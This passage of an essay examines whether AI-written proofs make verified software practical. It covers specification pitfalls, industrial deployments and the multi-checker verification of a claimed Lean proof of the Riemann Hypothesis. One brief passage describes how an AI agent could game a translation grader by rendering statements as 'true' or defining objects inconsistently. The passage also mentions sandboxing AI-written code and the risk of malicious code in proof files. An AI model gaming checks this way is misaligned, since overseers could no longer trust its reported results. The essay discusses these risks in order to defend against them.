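Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to "correctly defining the specification", and says that reading and writing specifications will still take expertise and careful thought. He imagines AI translating between English and the formal language. The translation might lose some subtleties, which he considers "a manageable risk", but he gives no evidence on how often this would happen.

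Others hope to automate this work as well. Galois barely addressed who would write the specifications in its first statement, and in its second it listed ambiguous specifications among the difficulties that future tests should cover. But it also advertises using AI to generate specifications from documents and policies. The boldest version is Don Syme's *Lean Squad* (2026), a GitHub experiment in which AI studies existing code, writes the specifications and proves the theorems, with almost no human work. Syme applied it to three codebases, and it produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. DeepMind, by contrast, had human experts review every specification in its work on Signal, where mistakes could expose private messages.

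People sometimes disagree about what a program should do. De Moura notes that a specification for a medical device or a voting system contains value judgments, and asks who decides what "correct" means. He says that publishing a formal specification lets others see what was decided, though it doesn't answer that question.

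## The case that the cost moves into the specification

Suppose AI could write any proof for free. Sceptics argue that verified software would still be expensive and sometimes unsafe, because somebody has to write the specification and get it right. Their case consists of three claims that people often run together:

- Specification cost replaces proof cost. For real software, a full specification takes as much work as the program, or more.
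- Nobody can prove that a formal specification matches what its author had in mind.
- For many systems, nobody knows the full requirement beforehand.

Better tools may change how much work it takes to write a specification, but no tool can prove that the specification matches what people intended. This limit is logical, so it applies to a one-line specification as much as to a long one. A requirement that nobody has thought of would be missing even if specifications took no effort to write.

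### Proofs that nobody reads

The best-known attack on program verification, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), dates from a time when people wrote the proofs by hand. It argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing and using it, not by checking every step of its logic. The author explains the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in their own work. Errors come out along the way, but this can be slow. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. In topology, an American and a Japanese group proved contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group gave way only after a third group's proof supported the Americans.

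Proofs about programs get no such attention because they are too long and dull for anyone to want to read. De Millo and colleagues concluded that people could only believe these proofs blindly or not at all. They also ruled out fully automatic verifiers, and thought that no program of any real size would ever pass one.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" was wrong about what machines could do. A small kernel can check a proof that nobody reads, and AI can now write many such proofs. But the paper's account of how people come to trust a theorem fits specifications well. A kernel can't check whether a specification captures what people intended, so people have to read it, argue about it, use it and notice what is missing. Mathematicians have done this with the definition of a prime number for centuries, but the specification of one company's billing system may get only two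 readers.

In a note on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, Leslie Lamport says the paper made excellent observations, but he thinks it contrasted sensible engineering with a view of verification held only by its most naive supporters, though he admits there were quite a few of them.

### Specifying a sorting function

Sorting is one of the simplest useful things a program can do. Suppose a user wants a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, and writes this in Dafny:

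```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

Here `a` is the input, `b` is the output and `|b|` is the length of the output. The postcondition is that no entry of `b` is larger than a later one. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies this, since an empty list has no entries to be out of order.

It is easy to leave a requirement out of a specification. *The Specification Spectrum*, an Imperial College London essay on AI-written code, does so in its example of property-based testing, in which a tool generates thousands of random inputs and checks a general rule on each. The example tests a sorting function, but its rule requires only that each entry of the result be no larger than the next, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

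The user might add that the output must be as long as the input, but then the program can return a list of zeros. If the output must also contain the same numbers as the input, the program can still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3. The condition the user needs is that the output is a rearrangement of the input, so that each number occurs as often as before:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

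A multiset is a collection in which repetition counts but order doesn't. The extra line gives the reader one new concept to understand and requires the prover to show that the program never loses or duplicates a number. But it also excludes every wrong output, because a list of numbers has only one rearrangement that is in order.

This is no longer true if the list contains records. Suppose a shop has a list of orders arranged by date and sorts it by customer. Each customer's orders should probably stay in date order, but the two conditions allow the program to reorder them. Programmers call a sort stable if it keeps records with equal keys in their original order. To require this, the user can add that picking out any one customer's orders gives the same list before and after sorting. Someone has to define "picking out" formally, and readers have to check that definition too. A user who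 requires stability without needing it also rules out the standard versions of quicksort and heapsort, which are fast, use little memory and work well for plain numbers.

The specification so far does not limit the running time. A program could try every rearrangement until it found one in order, which for 20 numbers could take 77 years at a billion attempts per second. The user can add a counter for comparisons and limit it to n·log₂ n for a list of n numbers, with the logarithm rounded up. For a thousand numbers the limit is 10,000. This excludes the 77-year program, but it also excludes insertion sort, which needs almost 500,000 comparisons in the worst case but is often faster for short or nearly sorted lists. The limit also does not bound the time in seconds, which depends on the machine.

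Finally, a Dafny `int` has no size limit, while many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. Merge sort, another common sorting method, often finds the middle of a stretch of the list by adding the positions of its two ends and halving the sum. If the list has more than about a billion entries, the sum can exceed the maximum and come out negative, and the program fails. A proof about unlimited integers would still be valid, but it wouldn't cover the 32-bit arithmetic in the running program. The user can rewrite the specification for 32-bit numbers, and then the prover has to show that no addition overflows. An easier option is to add a precondition that limits the length of the list, which callers of the function must then keep within.

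### Kinds of faulty specification

A specification is too weak if wrong programs satisfy it, as the empty list satisfied the first version above. Ladkin (2019) gives the extreme case in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", one step of logic proves that any program meets it. A practical way to look for weakness is to write a deliberately wrong program and see whether it passes. Automatic checks called coverage metrics also look for parts of a system that the specification doesn't constrain. According to *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, these metrics have found design errors in industry that early verification missed. They can't detect a requirement missing from both the program and the specification.

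A specification is wrong if it requires something the user doesn't want. Suppose the user wants names in alphabetical order, but the specification orders them by the codes computers use for letters. Capital letters have lower codes than small ones, so "Zoe" comes before "adam". Verification would then reject a program that does what the user wanted and accept one that puts "Zoe" first. Someone who tried the accepted program on a few names would probably notice the mistake.

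The assumptions of a specification can also contradict each other. Suppose the sorting function takes the ordering rule as an input. The author requires that if x comes before y, then y does not come before x, but also, thinking of "less than or equal to", that every item comes before itself. No rule can satisfy both requirements. A program only has to work for inputs that meet the assumptions, and no input does, so every program meets the specification. The author can rule this out by giving one example that satisfies all the assumptions. People call a specification vacuous if it has this fault or if it is so weak that wrong programs satisfy it.

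The last kind of fault is to leave out the environment, as the proof about unlimited integers left out the machine. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes a more alarming case. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The officials who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, saw no reason to think that a proof of correctness would have exposed the problem. The designers had not thought of the moon, so the specification would have left it out too.

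### When the specification is as long as the program

De Millo and colleagues accepted that people can specify algorithms such as sorting in a few lines that stay valid for decades. But they wrote that the specifications of real systems are often about as large as the systems themselves and change daily or even hourly. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate rates for travelling uphill and downhill.

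*The Specification Spectrum* makes the same argument about AI-written code. It uses the term "specification inversion" for cases where a formal specification of a messy application is longer and harder to write than the application, which it says is often true. The essay adds that programmers who write code by hand work out what the code should do as they go, so if AI writes the code, someone has to do that thinking separately. This seems right, but the essay offers no measurements.

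In *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2025) describe turning ambiguous requirements into formal specifications as the key remaining challenge. They report that writing and maintaining specifications can add up to 30% to development time. That is a serious increase, though much smaller than the tenfold effort that de Moura remembers. Specifying everything a large system does would presumably add more than 30%.

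Smith himself explains why a specification can be much shorter than a program. He specifies a milk round as one delivery to each store by the shortest possible route. The specification leaves out how to find that route, which is the hard part of the program. People can also reuse specifications. The one for sorting applies to every sorting program, so people only have to get it right once. The same is true of specifications for standard encryption methods and file formats.

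A payroll program offers neither advantage. It consists mostly of rules about who gets paid what, with very little clever method. The specification would have to repeat the 3,000 rates, and no other company could use it. A proof would then mostly confirm that two copies of the same table agree. That might catch a typing error in one copy, but not a rate that someone had misunderstood in both.

### From an intention to a formal text

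De Millo and colleagues raised a more basic objection. People begin with an informal idea of what a program should do, and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other "must necessarily be informal". Proving that a specification matches an intention would require writing the intention down formally, and then the same question would arise about that text. Others have since tried to turn this argument into undecidability results about translation, but the original argument doesn't depend on them.

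Smith illustrates it with a program that splits a number C into factors. The specification asks for numbers A and B with A × B = C. The user enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The user then rules out 1 as a factor, but the program could still return −1 and −14. Each program comes with a valid proof. Smith wanted computer scientists to call such a result "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", because it shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible.

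If the proof fails, either the program or the specification may be wrong, and Smith says that people almost always adjust both until they agree. De Millo and colleagues had pointed out that this weakens the result, since a proof is valuable only if the program and the specification were independent to begin with. The objection has become more relevant with AI, because if the same model writes both from one English request, both may contain the same misreading of it, and the proof will still succeed.

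The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1988), arguing that verification could not be a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance, even in theory. He was replying to claims like that of C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that purely deductive reasoning could in principle reveal everything that would happen when a program ran. Fetzer objected that this confuses algorithms with programs. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program, in his sense, makes a physical machine do something, and no proof can guarantee what the machine will do. For example, we can prove that merge sort puts every list in order, but not that a particular laptop will do so, because a memory chip might fail halfway through.

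The article caused an uproar. The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) and replied that all applied mathematics has this gap. A theorem about a bridge is really about a mathematical model of the bridge, and engineers trust it as far as they have evidence that the model fits. Barwise thought that models of computers were better than most, because people design computers and know how they work. But he agreed that some supporters of verification confused the model with the machine.

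The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Fetzer later insisted he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, and Fetzer (1990) wrote that we can't know how a system will perform without testing it. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. The developers of the verified seL4 kernel still test how fast it runs, the code they assumed was correct, and whether the interface is what they intended. Paulson adds that people don't seem to find bugs in the verified code.

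The sceptics are right that no proof can cover the step from intention to specification, but every way of making software includes that step. Programmers who don't write a specification take it while writing the code. Smith also conceded that trying to prove a program correct often exposes mistakes like the factors 1 and 14, because people have to state their assumptions.

### Requirements that nobody has thought of

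Smith asks us to imagine ordering a refrigerator from a supplier who will deliver anything that meets the contract. The contract requires a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, at most 200 watts of power, half a cubic metre of space and a cost below $100. The buyer also expects, but hasn't written down, that the refrigerator won't weigh more than a ton or fling projectiles across the room when someone opens the door. The contract is also too strict in some ways, since a good refrigerator would exceed the temperature limit if someone ran a toaster inside it.

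A human supplier would use common sense to fill in missing requirements. Smith noted in 1985 that computer programs had no common sense, but current language models have a good deal of it and could probably suggest many of those requirements. They would do best with familiar products, whose failures people have already written about.

Attackers make it much harder to write a complete specification, because they look for behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. Metz points out that a verified application may still behave in unexpected ways that let hackers in, since its designers can't anticipate everything. The sorting function, for example, might use a simple version of quicksort, which is very slow on certain lists and can take about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million entries. On a private computer this is a nuisance, but an attacker could send such lists to a public server to keep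 it busy. A specification without a time limit allows this, and its author may never have thought of sorting as a security risk.

In a column quoted by egdaylight, a blogger on the history of computing, the system safety specialist Nancy Leveson writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If so, proving that programs meet their requirements would prevent very few of these accidents.

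Galois proposes ruling out whole classes of bugs, which helps because whoever writes the specification doesn't need to know the attacks, or even what the program is for. Metz describes a common class, in which an application writes too much into memory and corrupts other data. A specification can forbid a program to write outside its own memory, and a proof that the program complies rules out every attack that depends on such writes. This approach works for dangers that people understand in general terms, but it would not have helped in the moon example.

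Sometimes the people involved want different things. Smith describes a chain that runs from citizens who want peace, through a president who thinks peace requires a strong defence, to a technician whose program has to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. He asks whose intention the program has to match to be correct. Writing the specification can at least show people that they disagree. Two departments may both ask for a "sorted customer list" and discover only when someone has to write the postcondition that one wants it sorted by name and the other by date. Without a specification, the programmer would have picked one, and the other department would have found out later. The departments still have to settle the matter between them, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't speed that up.

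## The case that it spreads only where specifications come cheaply

The optimists and the sceptics may both be right, but about different programs. A few lines can specify every sorting program, while a specification of the French railway's payroll would have been about as long as the payroll program itself. On an intermediate view, this difference decides where machine-checked proof will spread. Once AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will verify programs that already have a trustworthy specification, or that can share one source of specifications with many others, and will leave most of the rest unverified.

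Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, which grew out of a talk in late 2024, makes this case with a thought experiment in which aliens will destroy humanity unless they get a verified version of GCC, a widely used C compiler, within a year. That would be absurdly expensive, but people could probably do it, because they have verified a C compiler before and know what one has to do. If the aliens demanded a verified web browser instead, nobody could say exactly what they were asking for. The author doubts that anyone can write a precise and coherent specification of a browser, a word processor or even the PDF format.

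Useful specifications, according to Galois, are usually mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings. Designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels such as seL4 meet these conditions, but the author considers them "a tiny and very unrepresentative niche" and expects that if proofs become cheap, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck.

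Companies that deploy verified code seldom discuss this view, but it fits what they have chosen to verify. In the cases below, either someone else had already written most of the specification, or the specification was short enough to write without much trouble.

### A published standard

ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key and is designed to withstand quantum computers. The American standards agency NIST has published it as a step-by-step algorithm, so Microsoft's engineers did not have to decide what their code should compute. In July 2026 Microsoft released specifications and complete proofs for SymCrypt's Rust versions of ML-KEM and of SHA-3, another standard algorithm. Both Rust versions run in test builds of Windows.

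Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains the method using one part of ML-KEM, the number-theoretic transform, which turns a polynomial into a form that is faster to multiply. The standard describes it as three nested loops over 256 coefficients. The team copied these loops into Lean almost line for line, with some help from AI, so that reviewers could compare the two side by side. The Lean version is also a program, so the team could run it on official test data. They also proved that the loops carry out the intended mathematical operation.

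The Rust function overwrites an array of 256 numbers. Aeneas translates it into a Lean function, here called `ntt`, that takes one array and returns another, or an error if the Rust code would have stopped. In simplified form, the theorem is:

```
if   the array a is valid and represents the polynomial p
then ntt(a) returns a valid array that represents Spec.ntt(p)
```

`Spec.ntt` is the version copied from the standard, so the theorem covers both the result and the absence of errors. For some of the special instructions on Intel and Arm chips, the team has to trust small models reviewed by hand.

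The standard defines what ML-KEM computes, but a chip can still leak secrets while computing it, as in de Moura's TLS example. Microsoft Research's *Rewriting SymCrypt in Rust to modernize Microsoft’s cryptographic library* warns that every new chip optimization may open another such leak. Some of these leaks can't be seen in the source code, so Microsoft uses a separate tool, Revizor, to look for them in the compiled code.

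Many standards are also less exact than NIST's. DEFLATE, the compression method inside zlib, has had a public standard for decades. Senjak (2018) formalized it in Rocq and found the text hard to read and confusing in several ways. Nobody could verify that the formal version matched the text, so Senjak tested it on a standard collection of files. Project Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* lists cases the standard leaves open, as noted by a programmer who wrote a decompressor from that document alone.

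PDF is much harder to specify, even though it has a well-maintained standard. Galois spent several years formalizing that standard for DARPA, but most of the files in a large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. Users blame the PDF reader when a file doesn't open, so every reader repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Galois's formal specification neither matched the existing readers nor settled how they ought to behave.

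### An algebraic law

Some programs come in pairs that undo each other, and then the specification can be a single equation. For the Lean version of zlib, it is essentially this:

```
decompress (compress data level) = ok data
```

Here `level` is the compression setting, and `ok data` means that the decompressor reports success and returns the original data. De Moura explains that the first version had a one-gibibyte limit only because the AI needed some bound to finish its proof. In a newer version, which Lean showed in June 2026, the user chooses the maximum size.

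The following program satisfies the law for every file and every setting:

```
compress data level = data
decompress data     = ok data
```

It compresses nothing. A program that stored every file twice could satisfy the law as well.

A size requirement would have to allow for files that can't shrink. There are 1,024 possible files of ten bits but only 1,023 shorter ones, counting the empty file. If a program shortened all 1,024, two of them would end up identical, and no decompressor could restore both. The DEFLATE standard, which Project Nayuki reproduces, therefore gives a worst case in which a file grows by 5 bytes for every 32 KiB, or 0.015%. The specification could include this bound, but the program that does nothing would meet it too, because its output never grows. Users want compression because English text usually shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3. That ratio depends on the text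 as well as the program, so people have to measure it.

The law also covers only files the program compressed itself. Users mostly open files from other people, some of whom may be attackers. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes removed the theorems from the Lean version of zlib and had Claude attack the code with fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of strange inputs. In 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the Lean code. It did crash the ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program tried to reserve that much memory. Claude also found an overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program.

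### A general safety property

Almost no program should read past the end of an array or write outside its own memory. The designers of a language or a verifier can state such a rule once, and their tool then works out what the rule requires at each point in a program. Cuoq (2013) recalls in *Why verify zlib?* that in 2005 Tavis Ormandy found that the original zlib could write past the end of its memory. An attacker might have used this to run code on someone else's computer. A rule against such writes would have excluded the bug.

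ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives a small example from a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer format, which an engineer wrote in Lean. Some blocks in this format contain a single byte that the program has to repeat many times. The program reads the first byte of the block, and Lean then requires a proof that there is one:

```
0 < blockBytes.size
```

The function that fetched the block returns exactly the number of bytes given in the block's header. A short lemma shows that this number is 1 for this type of block, so the array isn't empty. The engineer had to help with the proof, but Lean generated the specification from the attempt to read the array.

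ImperialViolet also stated some deeper properties, for example that a decoding table has the right size and that every entry leads to a valid state. Writing these statements required understanding the format, but several language models could prove them in about 20 minutes, though they had to change some of the code. The finished decompressor was ten times slower than the standard one, but the engineer had written it mainly to learn Lean.

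Safety properties are also common in deployed cryptography. Slides by AWS (2026) list 191 proofs of memory and type safety for its C code for ML-KEM, and 193 for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. The team used the HOL Light proof assistant to prove that the parts written in assembly also compute the right results.

A program can be safe in this sense and still useless. For example, an image decoder that always returned a blank picture would never read outside its memory. *Formally Verified Quite OK Image Format* (Bucev, 2022) draws this distinction between two programs for the same simple image format. Bucev's project proved its own program fully correct, while the other, as far as Bucev could tell, had been proved only to have no run-time errors.

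### A small model of a policy language

Cedar is a language AWS created for rules about who may do what in an application. One rule might permit users to do anything with the task lists they own, and another might forbid interns to create lists. When someone makes a request, Cedar looks at all the rules and answers "allow" or "deny". Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe a Lean model of this process. The heart of it amounts to:

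```
if   no forbid rule applies and at least one permit rule applies
then allow
else deny
```

The team proved seven properties of the model. The simplest, "forbid trumps permit", is that if any forbid rule applies to a request, the answer is "deny". The proof takes a few steps, because a forbid rule that applies makes the condition after `if` false. A much harder theorem concerns the validator, which checks rules in advance. If the validator accepts a rule, running that rule never causes a type error, such as testing whether one user is less than another. That proof took 18 person-days, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*.

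The Lean model is 1,673 lines long and easy to read, but the code AWS's customers use is 15,693 lines of Rust. To check that the two agree, AWS runs both every day on millions of random rules and requests and compares the answers. By 2024, trying to prove properties of the model had exposed four bugs, and testing had exposed 21 more. Eight of those 21 were found by testing the parser and formatter, which the team had not modeled in Lean.

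Disselkoen and colleagues wrote that tools for verifying Rust code directly were not yet good enough for Cedar. Microsoft's proofs about SymCrypt suggest that such tools have improved since, at least for cryptography. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports a similar advance in C++. The company first proved a property of a small model of the balance checks in its blockchain software, and later proved that the C++ function was equivalent to the model.

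Even a perfect engine can't ensure that customers' rules are right. If a hospital means to let only doctors read a patient's records but writes a rule that permits all staff, Cedar will enforce the rule as written. *SymCert* describes how tools can check that a set of rules never grants unintended access, but the hospital still has to specify which access is unintended.

### A reference program

When a company replaces an old program, it often wants the new one to behave exactly the same way. The specification is then that both programs give the same output for every input. AWS was replacing the engine that decides who may access its customers' data. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how the engineers built a new engine in Dafny and compiled it into readable Java. They wanted to prove that the new engine always gives the answer its formal specification requires, and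 they wanted that specification to match the old engine's behavior.

Dafny could check the theorem, but only tests could compare the specification with the system in use. Before deployment, the engineers compared the two on 10¹⁵ samples from real traffic, which few other companies could do. A reference program also passes on its mistakes. Customers may want this if they have come to depend on those mistakes, but not if nobody has noticed them yet. New features have no old behaviour to copy.

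### One generator for 1,276 specifications

A company called Theorem Labs has gone further and automated the step from the old program to the specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a translation of *Logical Foundations*, a textbook written in Rocq, into Lean. The book contains 1,276 definitions and statements, and every translation needed a specification of its own. People wrote none of these. They wrote what the company calls a task-level specification generator, a program that takes any piece of Rocq code and outputs the theorem a correct translation must satisfy. It works as follows:

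1. The generator reads the Rocq source and writes a theorem: the translation is equivalent to the source.
2. An AI agent translates the source into Lean.
3. An existing tool converts the Lean version back into Rocq, because the theorem has to compare two objects in the same language.
4. The agent writes a proof that the original and the converted version are equivalent.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves exactly the generated theorem, and that it uses no extra assumptions. If it fails, the agent tries again.

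Suppose the Rocq code defines the days of the week and a function that gives the next working day. The theorem requires a one-to-one pairing of the Rocq days with the Lean days, so that the two functions return paired days when given paired days. If the Lean function sends Friday to Saturday instead of Monday, no proof exists and the agent has to correct the translation.

Equivalence was harder to define for statements than for days. Under the same definition, any two true statements are equivalent, because someone who has a proof of one can always exchange it for a proof of the other. The agent could then have translated "my C++ compiler is correct" as "true" and passed. Theorem Labs noticed this and also required the parts of the two statements to match. If the book assumes that real numbers exist without defining them, the grader also has to stop the agent from defining them in Lean as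 the empty set. That definition would contradict the book's assumptions about them and let the agent prove anything.

A mistake in an ordinary specification affects one program, but either of these would have affected translations throughout the book. A generator therefore saves people from reviewing 1,276 specifications only if they review the generator very carefully.

AI agents completed 1,237 of the translations, or 97%, without help. Of the other 39, six were especially hard and held up the remaining 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. Being able to build on translations they had already verified helped the agents. They never succeeded when they had to handle more than nine dependent pieces at once.

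Theorem Labs claims a speed-up of more than 350 times for the verification. Nobody did the same work by hand for comparison, so the company estimated how long it would have taken. It used the median rate from earlier projects, including seL4, of 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year, which gave 2.5 person-years for the book. At 2,080 working hours a year, that is 5,200 hours, about 350 times as long as 15 hours.

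The company writes that it applied the median to 215,000 lines of proof, but that would give 84 person-years. The figure of 2.5 roughly fits the book's 6,000 lines of Rocq statements, which are also the better thing to count, since the median refers to lines of program. A more serious problem with the company's own estimate of a 350-fold saving on this single book is that the 15 hours cover only the six hard translations, not the time people spent building the generator, the grader and the software that runs the agents. That time will matter less if the generator is used for many projects, but so far the company has reported only one.

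Theorem Labs expects the approach to work for any task that preserves a program's behaviour, such as translating it, making it faster or tidying it up. It argues that such tasks make up much of the work on a large program. It admits that textbook problems are not real-world software engineering.

### Easy cases and critical ones

A sceptic can accept all these results but say they are the easy cases. When Galois asks clients for a specification of a giant system, it may get two slides or 7,000 pages of requirements. If its engineers find that the system behaves differently, the client may say that the difference doesn't matter, or that the company changed that part six months ago. Even a program with a well-specified core has to deal with databases, caches and other people's libraries, which *The Specification Spectrum* calls the boundary problem. Both bugs in the compression experiment were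 outside the part the proofs covered.

Optimists can answer that the easy cases include much of the code that everything else depends on. De Moura wants to begin with cryptography, compression, storage engines, parsers, protocols and compilers. He cites Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library that survived two years of code review and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to fix. The code failed to check a length before reading from memory, so requiring a general safety property would have ruled out the bug.

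Some of this code is already very widely used. AWS has verified ML-KEM for a library that handles billions of operations a day, according to Kostic, Becker and colleagues in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*. Apple has verified code in corecrypto, the library behind encryption on all its platforms, according to AppleInsider's *How Apple turned to math to defend against next-gen attacks on encryption*.

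Both replies are correct but incomplete. Most programs don't have a specification that is easy to write, but a bug in a cryptographic library can do more harm than bugs in thousands of ordinary applications. The two sides name many of the same systems, including compilers and parsers, but disagree about what will happen after people verify them.

Past deployments can't show whether specifications limit where verification spreads, because while proofs were expensive, companies would have chosen small, stable and critical components anyway. A better test is what they choose now that AI can write many of the proofs. The conditional view will gain support if verification stays within cryptography, compilers and similar code even as proofs get cheaper, and lose support if companies begin to verify billing systems and browsers. Galois notes that compilers and microkernels became easy to specify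 only after half a century of work on the tools, so other software may become easier to specify too.

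## Whether the checker can be trusted with proofs no one can read

Optimists, sceptics and those in between disagree about specifications, but all assume that a proof is valid if the checker accepts it. This was a fairly safe assumption for most of Lean's history, because people wrote the proofs and an honest mistake is rarely one that a bug in the kernel would let through. AI has made the assumption less safe, because it writes proofs too long for anyone to read and has become very good at finding bugs in software, including proof checkers.

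The hardest test so far began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis.

### A proof without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that those others all have real part 1/2, so they lie on a single line in the complex plane. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof since 2000.

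Alpöge published a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. The proof was 17,374,215 lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He had worked on it for about six weeks and admitted that it used methods outside his field that he didn't fully understand, so even he couldn't vouch for the proof from having read it.

A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct" (quoted in Mint, 2026). The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the joint statement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public record of his own checks, and most of the details below come from press reports of that record.

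### From source code to an inert file

Sutherland first compiled the code, which means Lean ran every tactic and passed the resulting proof terms to its kernel. All 175,187 files compiled without errors. Dozens of other people also compiled them, according to unwire.hk.

Compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes a large computer. Kevin Buzzard recalls in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

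Successful compilation is weak evidence that a proof is correct if its author may be dishonest, because Lean is a general-purpose programming language and compiling a file can run any code the author put there. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warned users of an earlier Lean project that malicious code anywhere in that project, or in Lean itself, could compromise the verification.

Sutherland then listed the axioms behind the five main theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones. Roughly, these allow Lean to treat equivalent statements as equal, to pick an element from any non-empty collection, and to treat related objects as equal when it builds a new type from them. If Alpöge's files had assumed the Riemann Hypothesis or left a lemma unproved, the list would have included a fourth axiom.

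Next came the statement. Mathlib already had a definition called `RiemannHypothesis`, which in simplified form is:

```
for every complex number s,
if   zeta(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, ...
then the real part of s is 1/2
```

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) presented a formal statement of the hypothesis as part of Mathlib more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the definition to make Alpöge's task easier. Two independent comparison tools confirmed that his theorem matched this statement exactly. Sutherland also checked whether the proof led to other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a useful test of the definition because some of those statements don't mention the zeta function and would be hard to derive from a faulty definition of it.

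Few famous theorems are this easy to compare. For example, the AI company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, by Xena's count.

Alpöge's five theorems also cover the generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. They don't cover every kind of L-function for which mathematicians expect a similar result. The joint certificate covers only the original hypothesis.

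Finally, Lean can export a finished development as a list of definitions, statements and proof terms, which is safer for the checkers to read than Lean source code. The export contains no tactics or other code to run, so it can't interfere with the program that reads it. Someone also rebuilt the project on a machine with no network connection and got an identical proof file of more than 61.5 billion bytes, according to ENTER.CO. The match makes it very unlikely that a compromised computer had altered the file.

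### Five checkers

Several programs then checked the proof:

| Checker | Language | Proof of its own soundness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | No | Accepted every file |
| nanoda | Rust | No | Accepted the export in 27 min 42 s |
| lean4lean | Lean | In progress | Accepted every file |
| con-leche | Lean | Yes | Accepted the export in 3 min 15 s |
| con-ron | Rust | Yes, by way of con-leche | Accepted the proof |

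The times and the lean4lean result come from HeadTopics. Lean4lean reached a limit on computing steps in five files, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Two additional runs of the official kernel were still unfinished on 22 November, according to ENTER.CO, although that kernel had already accepted each file separately. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

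The proof took six weeks to find and less than half an hour to recheck. Compiling and exporting it took longer, but those steps also need only computers.

People have written Lean kernels in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives this as its answer to the concern that using one computer to check another may be circular. It is a good answer, but acceptance by all five kernels is weaker evidence than five independent checks would be. Lean4lean follows the official kernel closely, con-ron is a translation of con-leche, and all five implement the same logic.

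The lessons from the Riemann proof apply to software verified in Lean, but much less to software verified with Dafny or Verus, where usually no kernel rechecks the solver's answer.

### What it means to prove a checker sound

A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Lean's official kernel still has no proof of soundness, but in October 2026 Lean began to include two other kernels that do, con-leche and con-ron (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The nanoda checker has no soundness proof, though some reports on the Riemann proof credit it with one.

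In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO describes the first attempt that led to con-leche, in which the checker had to justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system based on sets. Within weeks of explaining the idea to Claude, he had it working on a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. With con-leche, the whole program is justified once, in advance.

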